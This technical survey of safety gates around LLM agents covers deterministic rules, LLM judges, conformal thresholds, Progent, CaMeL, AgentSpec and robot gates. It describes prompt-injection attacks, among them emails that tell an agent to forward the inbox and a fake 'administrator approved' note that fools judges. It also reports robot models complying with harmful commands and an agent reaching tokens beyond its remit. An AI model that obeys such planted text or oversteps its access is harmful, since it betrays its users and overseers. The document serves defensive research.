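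A gate can still return an accurate placeholder, such as "queued for approval", when the agent can continue without the action's effect. Monitors of the kind Reddy analysed can also edit results. One of Ligatti and Reddy's examples removes hidden files from a directory listing before the program receives it. A similar filter could have removed access tokens from files before the PocketOS agent read them, provided it could recognize a token.

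### An email and payments assistant

A July 2026 theory of agent gates assumes that tool calls are irreversible. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies.

| Policy | What the gate records | When the gate should block |
|---|---|---|
| A daily cap on payments to each recipient | A running total for each recipient and day | The payment would take the total above the cap |
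| Nothing sent after access is revoked | A flag that revocation switches on | The flag is on |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | A list of approved recipients | The recipient is not on the list and the message contains personal data |

A deterministic gate can enforce the cap exactly, regardless of the model's reasoning. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already paid a recipient $420 today, the gate allows a payment of $80 to that recipient and blocks one of $81. The gate needs a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could reset the daily total by giving a false one. The revocation policy is simpler to enforce because it needs only one flag.

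A gate enforces a policy exactly if it is both sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. A gate that blocks everything meets this requirement, but it isn't transparent, because a transparent gate changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply. A gate that allows everything is transparent but usually not sound.

The main theorem states which policies a deterministic gate can enforce with both properties. Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that do not yet contain a violation of $P$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the tests that the gate's rule language offers, such as comparing a total with a cap, and let $\Pi$ be the reliable yes-or-no answers that the gate can obtain from elsewhere, such as whether a volume belongs to staging. A register automaton is a simple machine with a finite number of states and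 some memory for values such as names and totals. If at least one history obeys $P$, then

$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi],$$

where $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ contains the sets of histories that such a machine can recognize with those tests and answers. In words, every violation must show in a finite history, and the gate must be able to recognize the violation from the facts it has.

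If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. It runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the history out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$.

The payment example shows why the policy must be a safety property. Suppose the policy requires a confirmation after every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, nothing in the history violates the policy yet. A transparent gate has to allow the payment, because an agent that intends to confirm would make the same proposal. If the agent then never sends the confirmation, the payment has already gone through and the gate has no action left to block.

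Having the gate decide at random does not help, and neither does having it replace the payment with another action. A replacement with the same effect leaves the problem in place, and one with a different effect interferes with an agent that may have been complying. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can wait. A designer could also change the tool so that conventional code makes the payment and sends the confirmation. The confirmation would then depend on that code and the mail server rather than on the agent.

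The policy on personal data is a safety property, since one forbidden email is enough to violate it. But it fails the theorem's other condition, because no simple test on the text of a message reliably determines whether it contains personal data. A pattern can match a card number, but it will miss "the patient in bed four, the one whose brother is the mayor". The gate therefore needs a component that interprets language, and any such component will sometimes be wrong.

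Some deterministic rules are hard to analyse even though a gate can enforce them. A rule language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero can imitate any computer program. No program can therefore determine, for every set of rules in that language, whether the rules could ever block anything. The cap and revocation policies avoid this difficulty because their totals only rise, and each new day gets a new total.

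### When the gate needs a judge

The gate can enforce the policy on personal data by using a judge, a language model that scores how likely an action is to be forbidden. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (forbidden actions let through) but increases false blocks (permitted actions stopped).

Suppose a judge's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for permitted actions and 2.5 for forbidden ones. This would be a fairly good judge, since a random forbidden action would outscore a random permitted one about 96% of the time. Even so, it could only achieve a very low miss rate by blocking many permitted actions.

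| Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

The chance of a miss also grows with each forbidden proposal in a job. If an agent makes 20 independent forbidden proposals, a gate that misses 5% of them on average will let at least one through 64% of the time.

No cleverer rule can improve on this table using the same scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, establishes this for any fixed information $I$. The lowest possible rate of false blocks at a miss rate of at most $\beta$ is

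$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min_{\varphi}\,\{\alpha(\varphi) : \text{miss}(\varphi) \le \beta\},$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over all rules based on $I$, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ is the share of permitted actions that the rule blocks. The best rule blocks an action when $I$ is sufficiently more likely for a forbidden action than for a permitted one. Extra code that only reprocesses a judge's score therefore can't beat the best threshold rule on that score.

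The same limit applies to a panel of judges that all read the same message, because the panel cannot recover anything the message does not contain. But a real judge may fall well short of the best possible use of the message, and combining judges can then help. In one comparison, the average of three judges ranked a forbidden item above a permitted one 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best of the three, though nobody tested whether so small a difference was due to chance.

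One test used 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, but the instruction for one came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. Only the user's instruction counted as authorization. A judge that reads only the call must score both the same, however capable it is. When the prompt included the instruction's source, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 116 pairs. A version with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. The gate's designer therefore has to supply the right information and choose a judge that uses it.

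### What conformal calibration certifies

The designer still has to choose a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to do so with a statistical guarantee. The designer collects $n$ examples of forbidden actions, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Suppose a job has at most $H$ tool calls and the chance of letting any forbidden action through should be at most $\delta$. The threshold is then the $k$-th lowest score, where

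$$k = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor.$$

With 99 examples, one call and a target of 5%, $k$ is 5. A new forbidden action's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 scores. Only the lowest five gaps are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

If $k$ is 0, no score is low enough to serve as a threshold, so the gate must block everything and the guarantee holds trivially. To avoid this at a target of 5%, the designer needs at least 19 forbidden examples for a single call and 399 for a job of 20 calls. Calibrating on whole jobs instead of single calls removes the factor of $H$ but requires a representative sample of whole jobs.

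The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular threshold may miss more forbidden actions than the target allows. It limits how often the gate misses forbidden actions, but not how often it blocks permitted ones. It also assumes that shuffling the forbidden actions seen in service together with the calibration examples would make no statistical difference.

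An experiment with 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier, shows how demanding this can be. The judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might plant, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Depending on the judge, a random attack goal outscored a random user request 66% to 86% of the time. After correction for multiple comparisons, no judge did significantly better than Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, whose figure was 81%, though the set was too small to detect modest differences. Larger models did not consistently do better.

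These scores probably understate how well a judge could perform in a real gate, because the judges received instructions without the surrounding conversation. A request to send money looks harmless if nothing indicates who asked for it.

The experiment repeatedly split the 132 items in half for calibration, which left only 17 or 18 attack goals to set each threshold. At a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates therefore had to block everything. At 10%, the gate with Gemma 2 missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At 20%, it missed about 14% of attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the data did not confirm that it met the target. Across all 92 combinations of judge and target, 24 gates blocked everything, 26 met their target even after allowing for uncertainty, and 42 met it only on average.

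Results were much better on an easier test of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, which included leaks of personal data. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge missed about 6% of forbidden calls and blocked 3% of permitted ones at a target of 10%. A good result on examples the designer wrote may therefore be weak evidence of how well a judge will handle a different kind of attack.

Attackers can also change the text given to the judge. In another test on AgentDojo, adding a short note that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. Gemma 2's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. For the other three judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the change was within statistical uncertainty. A stricter threshold would restore the guarantee if a designer could prove that no rewording raises the miss rate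 by more than some margin, but a test with one note cannot prove that. This attack does not affect the cap and revocation rules because they don't use the text as input.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

So far, we have assumed that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes. In practice, an agent whose call fails usually tries something else, which may be better or worse.

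Suppose two agents each make a forbidden first proposal 20% of the time. If the gate allows the first proposal, both agents then propose only permitted actions. If the gate blocks it, agent A still proposes only permitted actions, but half of agent B's second proposals are forbidden. Suppose also that the judge gives every proposal the same score and the owner won't accept any forbidden action getting through. The gate must then block every first proposal, and with agent B it must block every second proposal too. On average, it blocks 0.8 permitted actions per job with agent A and 1.3 with agent B. The two agents' records without a gate would look identical, so the owner could not use them to tell which agent they have.

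A gate can partly adapt by keeping a record of what it blocked. In one two-step model, the judge gives all second attempts the same score, but 60% of those that follow a suspicious first proposal are forbidden, compared with 2% after an innocent-looking one. If at most 5% of jobs may end in a forbidden action, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per job. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and a gate with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

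Reruns with a working agent show the same trade-off on a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 agent attempted 949 AgentDojo tasks while attackers planted instructions in the text it read. The gate's judge was either a 3-billion-parameter model with a low threshold or a 7-billion-parameter model with a higher one.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
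| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion judge, low threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but by blocking most of what the agent tried. More than half of the tasks were office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of calls there and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks could have been due to chance. Because the judges used different thresholds, the table does not show that the smaller model was the better judge.

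A second set of runs compared outcomes task by task in the 389 cases from the three groups where attacks had worked. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. The lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only when it was present. Some attacks may have succeeded only with a gate because a blocked agent takes a different route and runs into a different attack.

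That explanation is plausible, but the data don't fully establish it. Without any gate, the same 389 tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the first set of runs and 38 in the second, even at temperature zero. At least seven outcomes therefore changed between runs, so ordinary variation could account for the 5 new attacks under the strict gate and perhaps some of the 22 under the lighter one. Comparing two ungated runs task by task would show how many new attacks to expect from variation alone.

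The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks. Even where enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some of those failures may have occurred because the agents could not do the tasks. But a gate's owner still needs to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

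### Writing rules over facts the gate can observe

A deterministic gate can guarantee only the parts of a policy that its designer can write as rules about facts the gate can observe. For agents with a narrow job, those parts can be a large share of the policy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) went through the written requirements for three benchmark agents and judged which requirements conventional code could enforce.

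| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

Code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and nearly all of those needed only simple measures. For example, a tool can reject a request to cancel a flight that has already departed. Only five requirements needed tracking of the order of calls or the flow of information.

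These figures probably don't apply to agents in general. Language models wrote the medical policy, because the benchmark had none. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks on agent security and safety, and only five stated checkable rules for an agent's behaviour across tasks, all for agents with a limited set of tools. Rules that cover a coding agent that can run any command would be much harder to write.

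Code could not enforce requirements such as a neutral tone, a ban on invented facts, and some rules about the order of a conversation. Nor could it enforce rules that depended on common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing that rule with a more precise one that keeps the compensation tool locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check this, but the new rule would also block customers who ask explicitly in other words, such as "I want my money back".

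A gate that has been proven correct can still enforce a rule that differs from the intended one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate whose decision procedure has a machine-checked proof. The proof does not cover the translation of the policy from English into formal rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. The guarantee also holds only if the software reporting the state of the outside world is accurate and every consequential call goes through the gate. If a rule requires the customer's consent, the proof also does not cover the step that turns a free-form conversation into a record of consent.

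The email assistant's owner could avoid the judge by adopting a stricter rule, as Schneider describes, and blocking every message to an unapproved recipient. A deterministic gate can enforce that rule exactly, so no personal data would reach an unapproved address by email. But a new customer who emails a question would get no answer until somebody approved their address.

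## How deterministic gates have performed around language model agents

Several teams have put deterministic gates around working agents and measured how often harm still occurs and how many ordinary tasks the agents complete. The designs differ mainly in who writes the rules and when. In some, a person writes them before the task starts, while in others a language model writes them for each task or plans the whole task before it reads any outside data.

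### One tool call through Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a list of rules that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed recipient. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, sent to the user on Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent follows this instruction and proposes a call to the tool send_email, with the stranger's address and the contents of the inbox.

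Progent then does the following:

1. It picks out the rules in the current policy that concern send_email.
2. It goes through those rules, "forbid" before "allow", and fills the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold settles the matter.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

At this point the policy has four rules, which allow the agent to search for the original email, read the 20 latest emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to that name. Progent checks each call against these rules without using a language model. No rule covers send_email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task. The agent then proposes posting the summary to the user on Slack, and Progent allows this call because it matches a rule.

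A language model does write the rules, though. It starts from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which a logic solver checks. Changing "post to anyone on Slack" to "post to this user" passes the check. Adding send_email does not, so somebody has to approve it. But the permissions to read recent emails and post to Slack were additions too, and the need for them also came from the text of an email. The solver can distinguish an addition from a restriction, but not a legitimate addition from a malicious one. An approver who refused every addition would have left the agent unable to finish this job.

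On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, Progent reduced that share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In both tests the approver accepted every addition to the policy, as a careless user might. The results are evidence that the model usually wrote sensible rules and that enforcing them exactly helps, but they don't test the protection that approval is supposed to add. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, probably in part because the AgentDojo setup allowed common read-only tools in every task.

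Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. Users can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent.

### Fixing the plan in advance: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write the agent's full plan before the agent reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A "privileged" model receives only trusted text, such as the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the result to that colleague. A separate "quarantined" model writes the summary but has no access to tools. An instruction planted in the notes can corrupt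 the summary, but it can't cause a second email, because the program has no step for one. Outside data can affect which branch of the program runs, but the privileged model has already written every branch.

The interpreter that runs the program also records where each value came from. The owner can use this record in a policy, for example to stop private data from going to anyone who lacks permission to read it. However, the record omits some dependencies that arise through branches.

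Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) re-tested CaMeL with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The re-test is only partly independent because one co-author, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL. The researchers used no data policies, so their results measure the effect of the fixed program alone. For the security test, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each running CaMeL, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model.

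| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent passed outside data to another as if it were a trusted instruction. An extended version of CaMeL that keeps outside data separate from trusted instructions blocked every attack.

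On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL completes a comparable share of AgentDojo tasks. Both results may be right, since they come from different benchmarks and the newer one involves several agents working together.

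With GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a drawback on one benchmark and no measurable benefit on the other. The case for using it with such a model depends on attacks that that benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues think these attacks matter, and point to a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program could not respond to what it found. An ordinary agent can make another call when it discovers it needs more information, but under CaMeL that call is possible only if the privileged model foresaw the need. In some runs, an agent asked for data from one period, received data from a nearby period, and continued without accounting for the difference. The program also has to process each tool's output without the model having seen an example, so the researchers had to add a description of the output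 format to every tool. Progent's to-do list would be a particularly bad fit, because the privileged model cannot plan for instructions it isn't allowed to read.

This trade-off seems to be general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found no way of representing plans that allows both complete checking before the run and open-ended planning. The most recent system of this type, *Soteria* (2026), restricts planning, which lets it check more. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. Before anything runs, a program verifier carries these facts forward through the plan and looks for calls that would break the policy and points where the plan could get stuck.

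### Rules written by people and by models: AgentSpec

AgentSpec leaves the agent free to plan as it goes and lets people write the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule for a household robot is triggered by the action "pour" and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot may water a houseplant but not a laptop. A rule can instead ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

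*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested such rules on a robot agent with ten categories of hazardous task. Without the rules, the agent did worst on breaking and dropping things, where it carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks. With the rules, it carried out none in any category, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, and a company writing rules for its own agent has no such descriptions to work from.

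The test on a coding agent gives a better idea of how often rules err. The agent wrote 422 programs in response to risky instructions, but 58 lacked the flaw that the test was meant to detect. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules flagged every program that installed untrusted software, but only 3 of 25 with a side-channel vulnerability, which leaks information indirectly, for example through timing.

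Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules from a tenth of the test cases and tried them on the rest. For the coding agent, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs. For the robot, they report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, meaning that nearly everything the rules stopped was hazardous but that they missed more than a quarter of the hazards. (Elsewhere the paper gives 96% as the share of hazards stopped, which can't be right if the recall is 71%.)

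When o1 was told to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, including on houseplants. Its rule against misplacing a lit candle didn't check whether the robot was holding one. It protected the important configuration files it had seen as examples, but not similar ones. All of these rules ran deterministically. Their advantage over a model that makes the same misjudgements inside its weights is that a person can find the mistakes by reading the rules, but this only helps if someone does read them.

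### Code or a second language model as the checker

Nguyen found in *VerAct* that having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic mistakes for 33.5%. Even so, many developers would rather have a second language model approve each action than write rules.

A medication limit shows how these errors arise. Suppose a patient may receive at most 4,000 mg of a drug in any 24 hours and has had four 1,000 mg doses, at 14:00 and 20:00 yesterday and at 02:00 and 08:00 today. If an agent proposes another 1,000 mg at 13:00, the checker should refuse it, because all four doses fall within the past 24 hours and the new one would bring the total to 5,000 mg. At 14:30 the earliest dose no longer counts, so the same proposal is acceptable. A checker that adds up only today's doses gets 2,000 mg and wrongly approves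 the dose at 13:00. A few lines of code get this right every time, provided the record of doses is correct. A language model with a calculator and a query tool would probably do much better than one that reasons in text, but then code would be doing most of the checking.

VerAct therefore lets a language model propose actions and has symbolic rules check them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded in 80.1% and never violated a constraint. When the guard was code that a language model had generated, the success rate was 15.4%, so writing the guard as code is evidently not enough by itself. Generated guards might do badly partly because they block too much for the agent to finish, as o1's ban on pouring suggests. Either the agent or the gate could have caused VerAct's failures in the remaining fifth of episodes.

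*VReAct* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a much smaller scale. It pairs deterministic checks with an optional language model judge. In a pilot of 47 runs, the deterministic checks made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra model cost. The pilot used only ten questions, so the ratio could easily change with different questions.

Models trained to detect attacks do not look like a good substitute either. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDojo and found high rates of missed attacks and false alarms. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adding a detector to a GPT-4o agent cut task completion under attack from 61% to 32%. Determined adversaries can also defeat such detectors, which offer no formal guarantee.

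### Robots

A language model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when acting as an agent. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models harmful instructions for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the instructions as text requests but only 18–25% when controlling the robot in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but complied with every harmful instruction when controlling the physical robot. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a model's refusals in chat as a safeguard for its actions.

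The deterministic limits that robots usually have do not fill this gap. In the control loop that *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examines, fixed limits correct movements that are too fast or out of bounds, but slowly pouring water onto a laptop violates neither limit. The study proposes asking the same model, before the arm moves, whether the instruction is safe. A language model can add to the fixed rules here because it can identify that water would damage the laptop, a hazard that a speed limit cannot detect.

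SafeGate combines a language model with fixed rules. The model reads the command, a description of the room and what is known about the person being served, and lists possible hazards. The system tries to match each hazard to a human-written template that states how to prevent it, then applies the fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template or important information is missing, such as the contents of a bottle someone has asked for. Otherwise it authorizes the command, and the templates' conditions stay in force while the robot works.

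*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeGate with two language models on their own and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints. The benchmark has 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some so ambiguous that the right response is to ask for clarification.

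| Checker | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

Neither SafeGate nor the language models alone accepted any unsafe commands. SafeGate's fixed rules reduced false blocks, whereas GPT-4o alone hesitated over requests as simple as fetching a towel from a shelf. But SafeGate was much worse at asking for clarification. Obi and colleagues think its analysis resolved many of the ambiguous commands, but according to the benchmark's labels, it should have asked about all of them.

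SafeGate had zero unsafe acceptances out of 100, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The same team wrote the benchmark and the first hazard templates. SafeGate's deterministic rules act on a list of hazards that a language model draws up. If the model omits a hazard, the rules have nothing to match and will authorize the command. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but trials on a physical robot gave only qualitative results.

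*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports testing a narrower shield, which relied only on an onboard obstacle sensor, in 18 runs where a physical robot followed spoken-style instructions to reach a goal. The robot reached the goal in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield, but the collision rate was zero with the shield and 27.8% without it. In one failure, the tracking system gave the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided the obstacles because the shield did not use that system. The sample is small, but a gate for avoiding obstacles should interfere little with the task, since the harm is easy to measure and going around an obstacle rarely prevents a robot from reaching its goal.

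### Advice to plant operators: ADMITBench

Language models in industrial plants mostly advise people, so the check applies to their recommendations. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of such advice have focused too much on whether the model identifies the fault. A model may correctly diagnose that a reactor is losing cooling, but then recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or that the model has no authority to take.

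ADMITBench converts each recommendation into a structured record and puts it through five deterministic gates. They check that:

- the record is complete and fits the plant's safety case;
- the evidence is valid and current;
- the record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action;
- the action is within the system's authority and follows procedure;
- the predicted physical consequences stay acceptable over a period that the model cannot shorten.

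The model can have one of three levels of authority: advising only, proposing bounded actions for a person to approve, or acting within fixed limits. Its authority can shrink during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but the model can't gain authority by arguing for it.

A recommendation that fails any gate gets no score. If it passes them all, its score is

$$0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5,$$

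where $s_1$ to $s_4$ measure the quality of the evidence, hazard understanding, admissibility and physical consequences, and $s_5$ measures usefulness. Consider advice that is perfect except that the system has no authority to give it, so that $s_3 = 0$. A plain weighted average would be 0.80, which looks respectable. ADMITBench excludes it instead. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper actions, so a model can pass by handing over a decision that isn't its to make. One of the test cases, set in a distillation column, requires exactly that.

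The framework tests advice and does not gate actions in a running plant, and Misra and colleagues have not yet published results for any model. One project wrote both available plant profiles, for a reactor and the distillation column. Misra and colleagues plan to try the much larger Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. If they have to change the common evaluation code, they would count that as evidence against their claim that it works across plants.

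### Violations of the written policy

When a gate and a scorer apply the same rules, finding zero violations mainly confirms that the gate's code works and that every action passed through it. It reveals little about harm the rules don't address. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that a system of agents always follows its rules, but the guarantee doesn't cover badly written rules.

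Sterling's example of a shared budget shows how a rule applied to each agent separately can miss harm the agents cause together. Two agents share $100,000. One makes a $45,000 purchase and the other a $60,000 purchase. Each checks only its own records, so both purchases pass, although together they exceed the budget by $5,000. A scorer that examined the agents one at a time would also find no violation. Sterling proposes giving one component a view of the whole budget and sole authority to approve spending.

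Most of the tests are also short. Agents in the AgentSpec tests ran for an average of 25 seconds on coding tasks and 10 seconds on robot tasks, far less than many real jobs take. In a longer job, an agent has more chances to reach a state that no rule covers and more blocked calls to work around.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes a supervision layer that compares what an agent says it will do with what it does. They tested the layer by replaying logged failures from seven older models on four tasks. It would have intercepted the violations they observed, but a replay can't show what an agent would have tried next after being stopped.

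Benchmarks can also distort the count of completed tasks. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker's text replaces the file's contents, including the amount and the payee. No agent can then complete the task, regardless of its gate.

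## What each arrangement costs to verify

SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe robot commands, but its true acceptance rate could be about 3%. The same arithmetic determines how long an owner must test an agent before trusting it with a privilege. Gates and deterministic controllers usually take less work to verify because engineers can inspect them, and much of that verification stays valid when the agent's model changes.

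### Testing an agent that acts directly

When an agent holds a privilege itself, its owner has to judge its safety from its record. Suppose the agent causes harm with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without harm is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean record is good evidence against any $p$ that would make such a record less than 5% likely, so the limit lies where

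$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Showing that a system meets the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would take about 3,400 years.

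*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure rates in ordinary software. Its example is a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years.

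Repairing the software during the test doesn't help much. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as testers find and fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six such programs and calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. An engineer who rewrites an agent's instructions after each failure faces the same problem and may be worse off, because new wording can change the agent's behaviour on jobs it used to do well.

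Requiring two agents to agree before acting doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing either. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But the owner would have to show that the failures are independent enough to support that figure, which takes about as much testing as measuring the pair's joint failure rate directly.

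*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Modest reliability may be enough for some agents, though. Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, but if a system handles one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their reliability target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but many agents make dangerous decisions only occasionally.

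Suppose an agent deletes one storage volume a week, and its owner will accept one wrong deletion in 100 years, or one in 5,200 deletions. By the rule of three, if $n$ trials produce no wrong deletions, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the owner needs 15,600 trials without a wrong deletion. At five minutes each, they take 1,300 hours on one machine or 13 hours on 100 machines. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the owner needs about 24,700 trials in total with no second failure.

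The machine time is affordable, but somebody has to decide whether each deletion was right. At ten minutes per trial, that would take one person 2,600 hours, more than a year's work. An automatic check would take much less time. But if conventional code can reliably tell a right deletion from a wrong one, the owner could use that code to block wrong deletions before they happen.

The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work. A test set for staging jobs might well have contained no credential mismatch with an unrestricted token within the agent's reach, and the PocketOS agent could then have passed every trial. Attackers look for the inputs that cause failures, so they may succeed more often than a failure rate measured on ordinary jobs would suggest. When the supplier replaces the model, the owner has to run the whole test again, since the old results are for a different model.

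### Formal proofs about neural networks

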